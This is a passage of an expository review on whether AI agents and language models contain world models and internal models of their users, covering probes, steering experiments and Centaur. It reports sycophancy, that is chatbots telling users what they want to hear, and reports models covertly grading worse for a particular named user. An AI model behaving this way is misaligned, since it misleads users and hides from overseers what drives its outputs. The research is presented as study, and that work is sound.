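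Richens and Everitt prove that this works in general. An agent's best choices under all such interventions and mixtures of them are enough to reconstruct the causal model of every variable that affects its payoff, including variables the agent cannot observe. The exceptions are worlds with finely tuned numbers, such as those where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average. If the agent falls a little short of the best payoff, the reconstruction has an error roughly proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with the causal model can work out a good choice under each intervention.

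The result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent chooses well whichever variable one changes. Such an agent has in effect answered a huge number of Woodward's "what if things had been different?" questions, so it is no great surprise that it knows what depends on what. It is more surprising that its choices about one payoff are enough to reveal causal links among variables that nobody asked about. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model. This is close to the dependence account, and it doesn't include anything like seeing a situation from someone's point of view.

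### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the world fixed and vary the goals. They assume that the world has a finite number of situations, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any of them to any other. They also assume that the chance of a given action leading from one situation to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

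Imagine a robot in a building with a sticky door. A push opens the door with probability 0.7, after which it falls shut again. A researcher who doesn't know this number offers the robot two compound goals and lets it attempt either:

- show a green light, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- show a red light, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

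The robot can't influence whether a push works, so all it can do is pick the goal that is more likely to come true.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Light shown by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green |

The researcher goes through the values of k and finds that the light changes from red to green at 7. Subtracting one half and dividing by the number of pushes gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the light would change at 70 and the estimate would be 0.695. The researcher needs only the colour of the first light and never has to watch the door. Repeating this for every situation and action recovers the full set of probabilities.

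A less capable robot gives a blurrier answer. If it need only succeed half as often as the best agent, it may pick the less likely goal when the two are close, so its light could change anywhere from 6 to 8 and the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error for any such agent. If p is the true probability and n the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, then

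error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, since each push takes two steps and the light takes one. At depth 201, the error limit for the door is about 0.05 if the robot is perfect. Greater depth can make up for unreliability, but a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent would need a depth of 2,001 for the same precision. The limit is less informative for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the limit at depth 201 is about 0.01, which is as large as the probability, so even a very capable agent might treat the event as impossible.

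The result does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. If the robot has to open the door with its next action, it only needs to know whether pushing works better than pulling. It will push whether the success rates for pushing and pulling are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices of this kind don't narrow the possible range of any single probability, because the same choices would also be perfect in a world where every action works equally often, whatever that rate is. Such an agent may still have a model, but its success doesn't require one.

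Richens and colleagues also tried the recovery procedure in a simulated world with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked fairly well. For goals of depth 50, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.157 on average for the agents with the least experience and by 0.034 for those with the most. But the researchers built these agents around an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there, not whether capable agents end up with one.

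*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by covering agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see everything. For random agents, the failure rate must stay below one half, because guessing alone can achieve one half. In the door example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two lights succeeds half the time whatever the door is like, since exactly one of the goals will come true. It always does at least half as well as the best agent, but its choices carry no information about the door. Cifuentes proves that any agent that reliably beats this standard on long enough goals has to reveal the probabilities.

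### Whether the model is in the agent

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows that an agent's choices carry the same information as a model, although the title suggests that the agent has a model inside it. A version of Block's table that listed the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove the agent uses a model to plan.

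No table could cover every possible goal about this one door. Ten pushes can go 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ways, and a goal can count any selection of these as success, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible goals. An agent that handled them all would need something more compact than a table. But the recovery procedure uses only about ten of these goals, which a small table could hold. An agent's general competence therefore supports the critics' reply to Block, but passing the recovery test alone provides hardly any support.

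Virgo and colleagues go further and treat the model as partly supplied by the observer. They prove that whenever a system keeps something within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, which change consistently as signals come in. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The observer lists every combination of heater setting and temperature that can occur while the thermostat does this. If the heater is on only between 19 and 22 degrees, the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. Every combination on the list leads to another on the list, so the beliefs are never false.

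The interpretation depends on choices, such as what counts as a good temperature, and another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. It isn't arbitrary, because it works only if the pattern is there, as Dennett argued about real patterns. But the model may be trivial. Under this interpretation, a heater with one fixed setting that happens to suit the room has a single, unchanging belief that the temperature is between 19 and 25 degrees. Virgo and colleagues accept this and use it to explain why so many simple machines regulate well with apparently no model in them.

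This is a good answer to Conant and Ashby, and it applies to the bank that lends against deposits. It is weaker against Richens and colleagues, who recover the world's actual probabilities rather than beliefs that suit the observer. An observer may be able to attribute beliefs and wishes to an agent that acts purely at random, but could not recover the door's probability of 0.7 from the agent's choices.

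### What an agent has to remember

In the results so far, someone tells the agent what has changed or what its goal is. But an agent that deals with people usually has to find out for itself what each person is like. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that must do well in several environments without being told which one it is in, so it can rely only on its memory of what has happened.

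Suppose an assistant reminds two people, Ana and Ben, about a tax form, and both reply "not now". Ana will do the form if the assistant drafts it for her, and Ben will do it if left alone until tomorrow. Because the same reply calls for different actions, an assistant that does well with both must have something different in its memory for each.

Yamin and colleagues quantify this. Suppose the wrong action loses 10 points, the assistant faces this situation at least 80% of the time, and overall it falls at most 1 point short of the best possible result with either person. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, its two sets of memories must differ by at least 1 − 2 × 1/(0.8 × 10) = 0.75, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Someone who saw only the memory could then tell Ana's from Ben's at least 87.5% of the time.

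The memory could still contain very little. A single note, "draft first", would be enough, and the assistant needn't distinguish Ana from Ben where both need the same treatment. To show that the memory contains anything like a model, Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that it is good enough to estimate how well each action would serve a wide range of one-step goals. Under that assumption, they prove that one can approximately reconstruct from the memory what each action would lead to next. But this is already close to assuming that the agent can predict the effects of its actions.

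### A network that predicts orbits

These theorems concern agents that act. A system that only predicts can be extremely accurate and still lack the model one would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict each planet's next position. Its R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems outside its training data.

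Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this law by training it further to predict the force on a planet, using 1% of the data points from our solar system. They reasoned that how a system extrapolates from a few examples shows what it has learned. The network predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

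They then trained it on forces from a larger set of 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and didn't depend on distance. When they ran the same program on a simple predictor given the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

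Networks trained on the board game Othello did something similar. Their top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues trained such networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. The networks seemed to have grouped positions by which moves could come next rather than by where the pieces were. A system trained to predict people's next actions might similarly treat alike an employee who will resign to care for her mother and one who will resign because he can't stand his manager.

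A network that fails to extrapolate may still have some kind of internal model. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 slices with arbitrary codes, so the network first had to learn which slices were neighbours, and it had only partly managed this. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates in a somewhat simplified version of the task, and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. They then searched the network's internal activity for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, which Kepler would have used, and for Newton's forces.

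How well the network's activity encoded the ellipse and the forces depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, it encoded the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the forces less well, at about 0.9. With only two, the R² was 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse. A network limited to two positions can't fit a curve to a long history, but it has enough information to apply Newton's law.

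The network given 100 positions predicted better, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that represented the forces less precisely. Liu and colleagues suspect that the other network would do better in situations far from its training data, but they did not test this. The first network did have a model, since an ellipse is a good model of an orbit, though it doesn't describe the forces.

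### Risk scores and personal agents

A one-shot risk score fails most of the assumptions in these theorems. Nubank's model only estimates whether a customer will be late with a payment in six months, and doesn't pursue goals of any depth. If the bank uses the estimate to approve or refuse a loan, the nearest case is the agent with immediate goals, whose success requires no model. The comparison isn't exact, because the score is a probability and not just a choice. A well-calibrated score, unlike the robot's choice between pushing and pulling, indicates how often such customers pay late under the bank's present practice, but not how often they would if the bank treated them differently.

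Richens and Everitt's theorem comes closer, because it covers single decisions, including classification. For it to apply, a score would have to stay accurate after a change to any of the variables that affect the outcome, provided somebody reported the change. Their example is a doctor who ranks patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep ranking patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A credit score like SCHUFA's, with its twelve fixed criteria, has no input for reporting such a change. Tests of a score on new customers from the same population don't involve such a change.

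The recovery procedure also assumes that an agent can return to the same situation again and again and face the same odds, as it could with a sticky door. But a borrower whom the bank has refused once may behave differently the next time, and nobody can go back to the time before their first child. So the theorems give no reason to think that an accurate risk score must contain a model of the person. It could have learned one anyway, as the orbit network learned ellipses, but we would need other evidence to know.

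A personal agent that works for Ana over a year is a better candidate. Its goals might include filing her forms, arranging her travel and settling disputes with her landlord. Many of these take dozens of steps that depend on how she reacts, and the agent sees and remembers the results. If it did nearly as well as the best possible agent across a wide range of such goals, its choices would have to carry a good deal of information about how she responds to its actions.

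It is hard to establish that the agent does that well. Nobody knows how often the best possible agent would succeed with Ana, so an 80% completion rate could be close to the best achievable or far below it. Much of what the agent needs to know may also be true of nearly everyone. Yamin and colleagues' result implies that it has to remember something particular to Ana only where she needs different treatment from other people. Similarly, predicting the item mean is good enough until someone asks how she deviates from it.

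The recovered model would also be limited to the situations used to describe the agent's world. If these are "form filed" and "form not filed", the model consists of the odds that Ana files a form after a reminder, a draft, or a week of silence. All three odds could be accurate even if the model included nothing about why she can't stand forms.

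## What language models represent about their users

The theorems leave open whether a system that predicts people well contains a model of them. Researchers with access to a language model can investigate this more directly, by recording and altering the long lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for help with her tax form and mentions that she has three children and has put the job off for weeks. The chatbot replies in short, reassuring steps and points her to a free filing service. It may have inferred that she is anxious and short of money, or it may only have produced the words that usually follow a message like hers.

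Asking a chatbot doesn't settle what it represents about its user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, warn that language models are highly unreliable at describing how they arrived at an output. Newer models also seldom mention the user in their written reasoning, even when the user's identity affects the answer. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave 24 models the name and email address of a supposed user and set them unrelated tasks, such as grading an answer. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the character training of Anthropic's Claude models, 21 of the 24 gave lower grades than they did for ordinary Gmail users, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. Yet in the main experiment, on two Claude models, the reasoning referred to a recognisable user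 in fewer than 1% of trials.

Evidence that the model represents an attribute of Ana's, such as her income, is not enough to conclude that the chatbot understands something about her. One would also have to show that the chatbot uses this information when it answers, that the information is true, and that it fits with the model's other inferences about her.

### Reading an attribute

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. In the small models that outside researchers usually study, the list has about 4,000 entries. A probe is a small classifier that reads an attribute from such a list, h. It is often a logistic regression like those that banks use for credit scores, with a weight w for each entry in the list and an offset b:

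score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If h had only two entries instead of 4,000, it might be (2, 1). With weights of 3 and −2 and an offset of −1, the score would be 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 and the probability would be 95%. For an attribute with several values, such as age group, the probe calculates a score for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

Chen and colleagues trained probes on conversations in which ChatGPT and Llama played users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic status, because conversations with users whose attributes are known are scarce. A probe of the middle layers distinguished upper-class from lower-class users with 97% accuracy, according to a lecture by two members of the team, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*.

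This could just mean that language models play rich and poor people as caricatures. In a follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied their probes without further training to comments by real Reddit users who had stated their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time. That is less impressive if most of the users were men, since always answering "male" would also do well.

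A probe might also react to words regardless of whom they describe. Viégas and Wattenberg call this the difference between a world model and a word model. They tested car brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce in two sentences, "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car". Both contain the brand, but only the first is evidence that the speaker is rich. They took the results to show that the probe for socioeconomic status picks up something about the user and not just the brand name.

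Real conversations are harder, because people seldom state their income. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) put statements such as "I don't have much money" in front of ordinary requests and trained probes on the result. On other requests with such statements, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 in all three models tested, using a version of F1 that averages over the values of an attribute. Guessing would score about 0.34. The same probes scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations, while probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. Near-perfect scores on users who describe themselves are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe works on Ana.

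Nobody knew the true attributes of the people in those real conversations. Holmov and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and checked whether a probe matched the model's own answers.

### The user and the model's estimate

Researchers choosing a test need to distinguish who a user is from what a model has inferred about them. A probe trained on facts about users learns whatever their messages reveal, which may not be what the chatbot acts on. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, therefore start from behaviour. They continue a conversation with a question, such as where to renew a driving licence, whose answer depends on the user attribute being studied. If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has in effect placed the user in Japan. They call this the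 model's revealed belief. "Belief" here is shorthand for information that shapes the output, much as in Dennett's account.

Choi and colleagues then trained a decoder, a copy of the language model that takes in recorded activity and answers questions about it in plain words, for instance "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Their training data covered 80 attributes. In a typical example, the model is given a hidden instruction stating that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's answer reflected the instruction. They gave the decoder only the activity from the user's message, so that it couldn't copy the instruction.

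They also tested the decoder on real conversations with people who had filled in a survey about themselves. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the decoder's reading of gender matched the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' actual genders did. It had evidently picked up the model's estimate of gender rather than the user's actual gender, and the two often differed.

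These were also the clearer cases, because Choi and colleagues had kept only conversations in which two follow-up requests, for a Wikipedia entry and an obituary, implied the same gender. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder matched the survey only 47% of the time. Guessing the more common gender for everyone would probably have done at least as well. The researchers could not find follow-up requests without heavy bias for this larger model, or for attributes other than gender. So we have good evidence that a model's estimates of its users can be read, but much less evidence that those estimates are accurate for real people.

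### Changing the activity

Information can be present in a network without affecting its behavior. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, clearly separates four user age groups, but that the model is poor at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it.

To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers steer it. They add a multiple of a direction v to the internal activity and watch the answer:

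h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets how far the activity moves, and its sign sets which way. The direction v is often the probe's own list of weights, which would be (3, −2) in the example with two entries. Setting α to −0.5 then changes the activity from (2, 1) to (0.5, 2), so the probe's score falls from 3 to −3.5 and the probability falls from 95% to 3%. These drops follow from the arithmetic, so the experiment is informative only because the later layers might have been unaffected by the change.

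Language models use what they represent about a user when they answer. In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg's lecture, a user in Boston asks how best to get to Hawaii. With socioeconomic status set to "middle", the chatbot mentioned direct and connecting flights. When the researchers steered it towards "low", it answered that there were no direct flights from Boston. Steering had changed a factual claim, not just the tone. Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated such interventions on 120 requests and found the same effects as when they stated the attribute in the conversation. Raising the model's estimate of the user's status step by step also raised the prices of the items it suggested.

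Holmov and colleagues built a tool that reads and steers with the same representation. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user of each conversation, covering 13 attributes from gender and income to trust in AI, and recorded how probable it made each option. They then compressed the model's activity after the conversation into 128 numbers, u, and wrote these into a second copy of the model that saw only the question:

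u = A h(conversation)

h′(question) = h(question) + B u

Training adjusted the matrices A and B until the second copy's answers came as close as possible to the first copy's. The second copy never receives the conversation, so anything specific it gets right about the user must have come through the 128 numbers.

To steer a model from "male" to "female", for example, they averaged u over the users the model had classed as women, subtracted the average for those it had classed as men, and added the difference. They counted how many of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user flipped, and compared this with the number that flipped when they steered in the uncompressed activity or added a random direction.

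| Model | Steering with the 128 numbers | Steering in the full activity | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Disturbing Qwen's activity in a random direction flipped more than a quarter of its answers, so the 51% flip rate from steering is weaker evidence than it appears. Steering also changed open-ended output, such as the protagonist of a story or the film a model recommended. Changing a model's estimate of the user's intentions affected how often it refused requests.

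Steering pushes a network into states it might never reach by itself, so evidence from undisturbed conversations is also useful. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared matched conversations with and without a demographic cue in five models. An internal signal correlated with how much the model's recommendations changed, with coefficients of up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the cue's influence, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics.

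### Assumptions that lead to flattery

Some of the most detailed evidence on how models use what they represent about users concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suspected that chatbots flatter because they assume users want comfort when the users actually want information. They gave several models requests for personal advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had the models describe the user. "Seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the descriptions.

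They then had the models rate each user from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as whether the user wants emotional support, wants information or is in the right. A probe learned to predict each rating from Llama's internal activity, averaged over the whole prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the mean R² was 0.64, rising to 0.91 for emotional support. A probe could score well just by recognising the type of prompt, because the prompts ranged from family quarrels to trivia questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore also calculated the AUC within each collection of prompts, and the averages across collections were between 0.81 and 0.85.

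Next they used the probes' weights as steering directions, at nine strengths from −4 to 4, and had another model rate the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers became more validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted support or was right, and less validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help. The rank correlations between steering strength and validation were mostly above 0.89 in absolute value, so the effect was consistent, but rank correlations don't measure how large it was.

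Steering had weaker effects on other kinds of sycophancy. It did little to stop the model accepting a user's questionable premise, and its effects on factual questions and on false beliefs about cancer were small and inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that changing an assumption about the user can't supply medical knowledge the model lacks.

### What a steered direction carries

A weakness of these experiments is that a direction may represent something that often appears alongside the labelled attribute in text, rather than the attribute itself. A direction labelled "wants emotional support", for example, may represent warm wording or the topic of family quarrels. Adding it would then make answers more comforting without changing any estimate of what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may capture correlated features of language, or that some unidentified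 factor may produce the effect.

The researchers offer several checks in reply. Probes trained on one set of advice requests worked nearly as well on the other datasets, so they hadn't just learned to tell the datasets apart. The researchers also added "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the same sentence with "not" to 300 prompts, and did the same for the other assumptions. All but two of the probes gave significantly higher readings for the positive version. This is a good test because the two versions contain almost the same words. Finally, steering along directions trained on sycophancy cut a standard measure of answer quality by more than half, whereas steering along the assumption directions cut it by about a tenth at most. The assumption directions must therefore differ from the sycophancy directions, though this doesn't show that they represent assumptions.

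One result favours the objection. Cheng and colleagues expected that steering a model to assume the user wants objectivity would make it less sycophantic, but its answers became more evasive. They suggest that a less objective answer is more opinionated and therefore more direct. If so, the steering direction was at least partly changing the style of the answer rather than the model's estimate of the user.

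Holmov and colleagues compared their directions with random ones and found that the effects don't come from disturbance alone, but a direction for a correlated feature would pass that test too. Their other results suggest that the labels are imprecise. When they steered one attribute in Llama, answers about the other twelve flipped 37% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the intended attribute. The directions for moving a user from hostile to conversational, from sceptical to trusting, from adversarial to benign and from low to high tolerance of errors were also nearly identical, so steering with any of them would change roughly the same thing.

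Balancing the dataset can remove some of these correlations. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) uses 2,500 invented dialogues spread evenly over all combinations of gender, race and class. A probe for class then can't succeed by detecting race, as it could if most of the poor users in the training data were Black. Balancing doesn't stop a probe from relying on vocabulary associated with the attribute itself, such as talk of discounts.

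To address this, Choi and colleagues intervened in a different way. They traced which neurons contributed most when Llama inferred that a user came from a particular country, and found sets of 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Increasing the activity of the French set made the model more likely to give a user's country as France, even for a user who had written about starting each day with kimchi stew. The decoder's output changed to match, although the researchers had never trained it on such interventions. This agreement makes it less likely that the decoder relies on some feature of its own training data. But the result could be the same if the neurons promoted the word "France" in any context, since the model only had to name a country. A stricter test would require an answer that depends on the user's country but doesn't name it, such as which currency to compare with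 the dollar.

Choi and colleagues also found that a decoder could read attributes accurately without being useful for steering. A decoder that used activity from one middle layer was about as accurate as one that used every layer. But when they used the single-layer decoder to alter the activity, its reading changed much more than Llama's behaviour did. They could steer Llama reliably only with the all-layer decoder. High reading accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a decoder has found the information the model relies on.

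Another problem is that a decoder is itself a language model and may guess. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a later Transluce method that forces the activity through a narrow bottleneck before a second model uses it to predict behaviour. The bottleneck limits the information available to the second model.

Together, the experiments strongly suggest that internal activity related to the user's attributes affects the answers, at least in fairly small open models. They do not show that the activity represents exactly the attribute it is labeled with.

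### Acting on a wrong picture

An estimate can pass every reading and steering test and still be false. Choi and colleagues give the example of a model that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. Suppose Ana asks whether her landlord may enter the flat while she is away. She only wants to know about notice periods, but the chatbot infers that she is suspicious by nature. It might then dwell on what the landlord could be looking for. A probe would correctly detect the estimate, and steering would confirm that it shaped the answer.

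Anthropic found that early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with two networks, one that describes the model's internal activity in words and one that tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions suggested that the model already represented the user as a native speaker of the other language long before it answered. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

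These descriptions need checking, because the method often invents details and is more reliable about general themes. The researchers found independent support in the training data, which included prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. Training on these examples rewarded the model for guessing a hidden native language from faint cues. The guess was correct for those examples but wrong for the people who later wrote in English.

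It is harder to say whether the assumptions behind sycophancy are wrong. Cheng and colleagues showed people messages phrased to hint at a wish for reassurance. 94% chose emotional support or validation over information when asked what the writer was seeking from another person, and 58% did when asked what they would expect if they sent the same message to an AI system. For the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models' ratings for validation-seeking averaged above 0.72, which the researchers interpret as a habit the models learned from conversations between humans.

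The gap doesn't show that the models are usually mistaken, because most people expected support or validation even from an AI. The two questions also differed in more than the listener, since one was about what the writer wanted and the other was about what the respondent would expect to get. A model that assumes everyone posting such messages wants comfort would be right about many of them and wrong about a large minority. It would resemble the system that predicts the item mean for both Ana and Ben.

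As one remedy, Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that lets users see and change the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In an early trial, participants were very interested, but five felt some discomfort and several came to trust the chatbot less. The dashboard lets Ana correct a mistaken impression, as she could in conversation with a person, but only for attributes the developers included.

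### Whether the picture hangs together

In the abstract of their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues call the user model "a basic mechanism of implicit social cognition". That description fits in a strong sense only if the model's estimates are connected. If a chatbot lowered its estimate of Ana's income, it should also lower its estimate of the chance that she could pay an accountant, but it shouldn't change its estimate of her native language.

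To represent a user, a model must at least attach each fact to the right person. If Ana writes that her mother is a nurse and she is a physicist, a model that registers only "nurse" and "physicist" doesn't represent either person. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) presents probes intended to recover whole statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse" and "Laura works as a physicist". This goes beyond reading one attribute at a time, but a list of correct statements still isn't a model of how those facts relate to each other.

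There is little evidence about the connections. Yan and colleagues found that when a conversation contained several demographic cues, the internal signals for those cues largely added together, but their effects on the output did not. Later parts of the network therefore combine the signals in a more complicated way, which could be sensible reasoning about a person or just interference between the signals. Whether one cue's influence could be removed without affecting the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

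The 37% of other answers that flipped in Holmov and colleagues' experiment can be explained in the same two ways. Some changes may be reasonable, since a person with a high income is more likely to have gone to university. Others may have happened only because the tool is imprecise, and we can't separate the two using an average flip rate.

Models also seem to lack a consistent default picture of the user when they have little information. *What gives you away how LLMs form opinions of you* replicated Chen and colleagues' probes and found that a neutral message scored 2.75 for "male", a probability of 94%. Writing "dad of three" raised the score to 5.5, or 99.6%. "Mum of three" lowered it by the same amount, but because the score started high, it only fell to 0, or 50%. The high starting score may come partly from the probe, whose offset depends on its training data. But Holmov and colleagues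 also found that the average user in their three models was male, European and on a middle income, though with low confidence. Yet when Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. These last two studies had one model in common, so its apparent default depends on how it is measured.

Most of what these models represent about a user is common to all users. In Holmov and colleagues' data, the 128 numbers for different people pointed in nearly the same direction, and only about 20% was specific to the individual. That remainder contains real information, since a mapping between two models could carry one model's estimate of a user over to the other in 53 to 54% of cases where they disagreed, compared with 30% for a random mapping. But the 13 estimates cover broad attributes such as education and mood, not reasons, such as why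 Ana keeps putting off her tax form. The same tool could test whether even the broad attributes are connected as they are in people. Researchers could lower the estimate of Ana's income, record which of the other twelve estimates rise or fall, and compare the pattern with how those attributes vary together in a real population.

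## Whether predictions of people survive a change of task

We can also test whether a system models a person without looking inside it, by changing the person's situation. Suppose Marta's company starts calling its annual bonus a "loyalty payment". Someone who knows she is waiting for the bonus before resigning wouldn't change their forecast. But if the company moves the payment from March to September, they should change their forecast from April to October. Software that has only learned that people tend to resign in spring would still predict April.

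A system that understands why people act as they do should keep its predictions when a change doesn't affect their reasons, and revise them in the right direction when it does. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that chooses well under every possible change must have learned a causal model. Real experiments make only a few changes, so what we can conclude from them depends on which changes they make.

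### An artificial participant

The largest attempt to predict people across many tasks is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They gathered 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices, and turned each participant's session into text. Each transcript gives the instructions and then records, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what they won. Centaur gets only what the person has done so far in the experiment, whereas the digital twins get a description of the person.

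Binz and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They kept its existing parameters fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained to predict the human choices in the transcripts. Only errors in predicting those choices counted, not errors in predicting the wording of the instructions.

Accuracy here is the average of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. This is the measure of surprise used earlier for Marta's resignation, with a different logarithm base. A model that gave the chosen option 80% scores 0.22 for that choice, and one that gave it 50% scores 0.69, so lower is better. The percentages in the table are these averages converted back into typical probabilities.

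| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues held back the data from a tenth of the participants. They compared Centaur with 14 psychological and statistical models, including prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risky gains and losses, and learning models that update the value of an option after each reward. Centaur predicted better than the model it was compared with in all but one experiment. The comparison slightly favored Centaur, because each of the other models had to use one group of settings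 for all participants, while Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to pick up differences such as how cautious they were.

The other tests changed the task. In one experiment from the training data, people choose spaceships that take them to planets where they look for treasure. Centaur also predicted people well in a version that was not in its training data, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. This change, like renaming the bonus, should make no difference.

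Adding a third option to a two-option gambling task is a bigger change. On the three-option version, the psychological model did barely better than guessing (33% for each option), but the researchers had fitted it to the two-option version. Centaur's training data included no other gambling task of this kind with exactly three options, though it included some with more.

Centaur beat Llama on the logic problems, which were the furthest from anything in the training data, but it may still have predicted people's answers poorly. The problems came from the American law school admission test, and if they kept that test's usual five answers, giving each answer a 20% chance would have done slightly better than Centaur. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also captured people's behaviour in six more kinds of experiment from outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games.

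### A model without a theory

Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has not faced severe tests, lacks the basic limits of a human mind, and would explain little even if it behaved like a person.

According to the objection about severe tests, a model can predict choices well on average yet fail to reproduce the effect an experiment was designed to reveal. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one, and a few rounds later the player switches for good. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. It misses only the switch, the one choice that shows the player has learned something. If the rule were used to generate a whole sequence of choices, rather than to predict each one from the player's last choice, the sequence would never include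 a switch.

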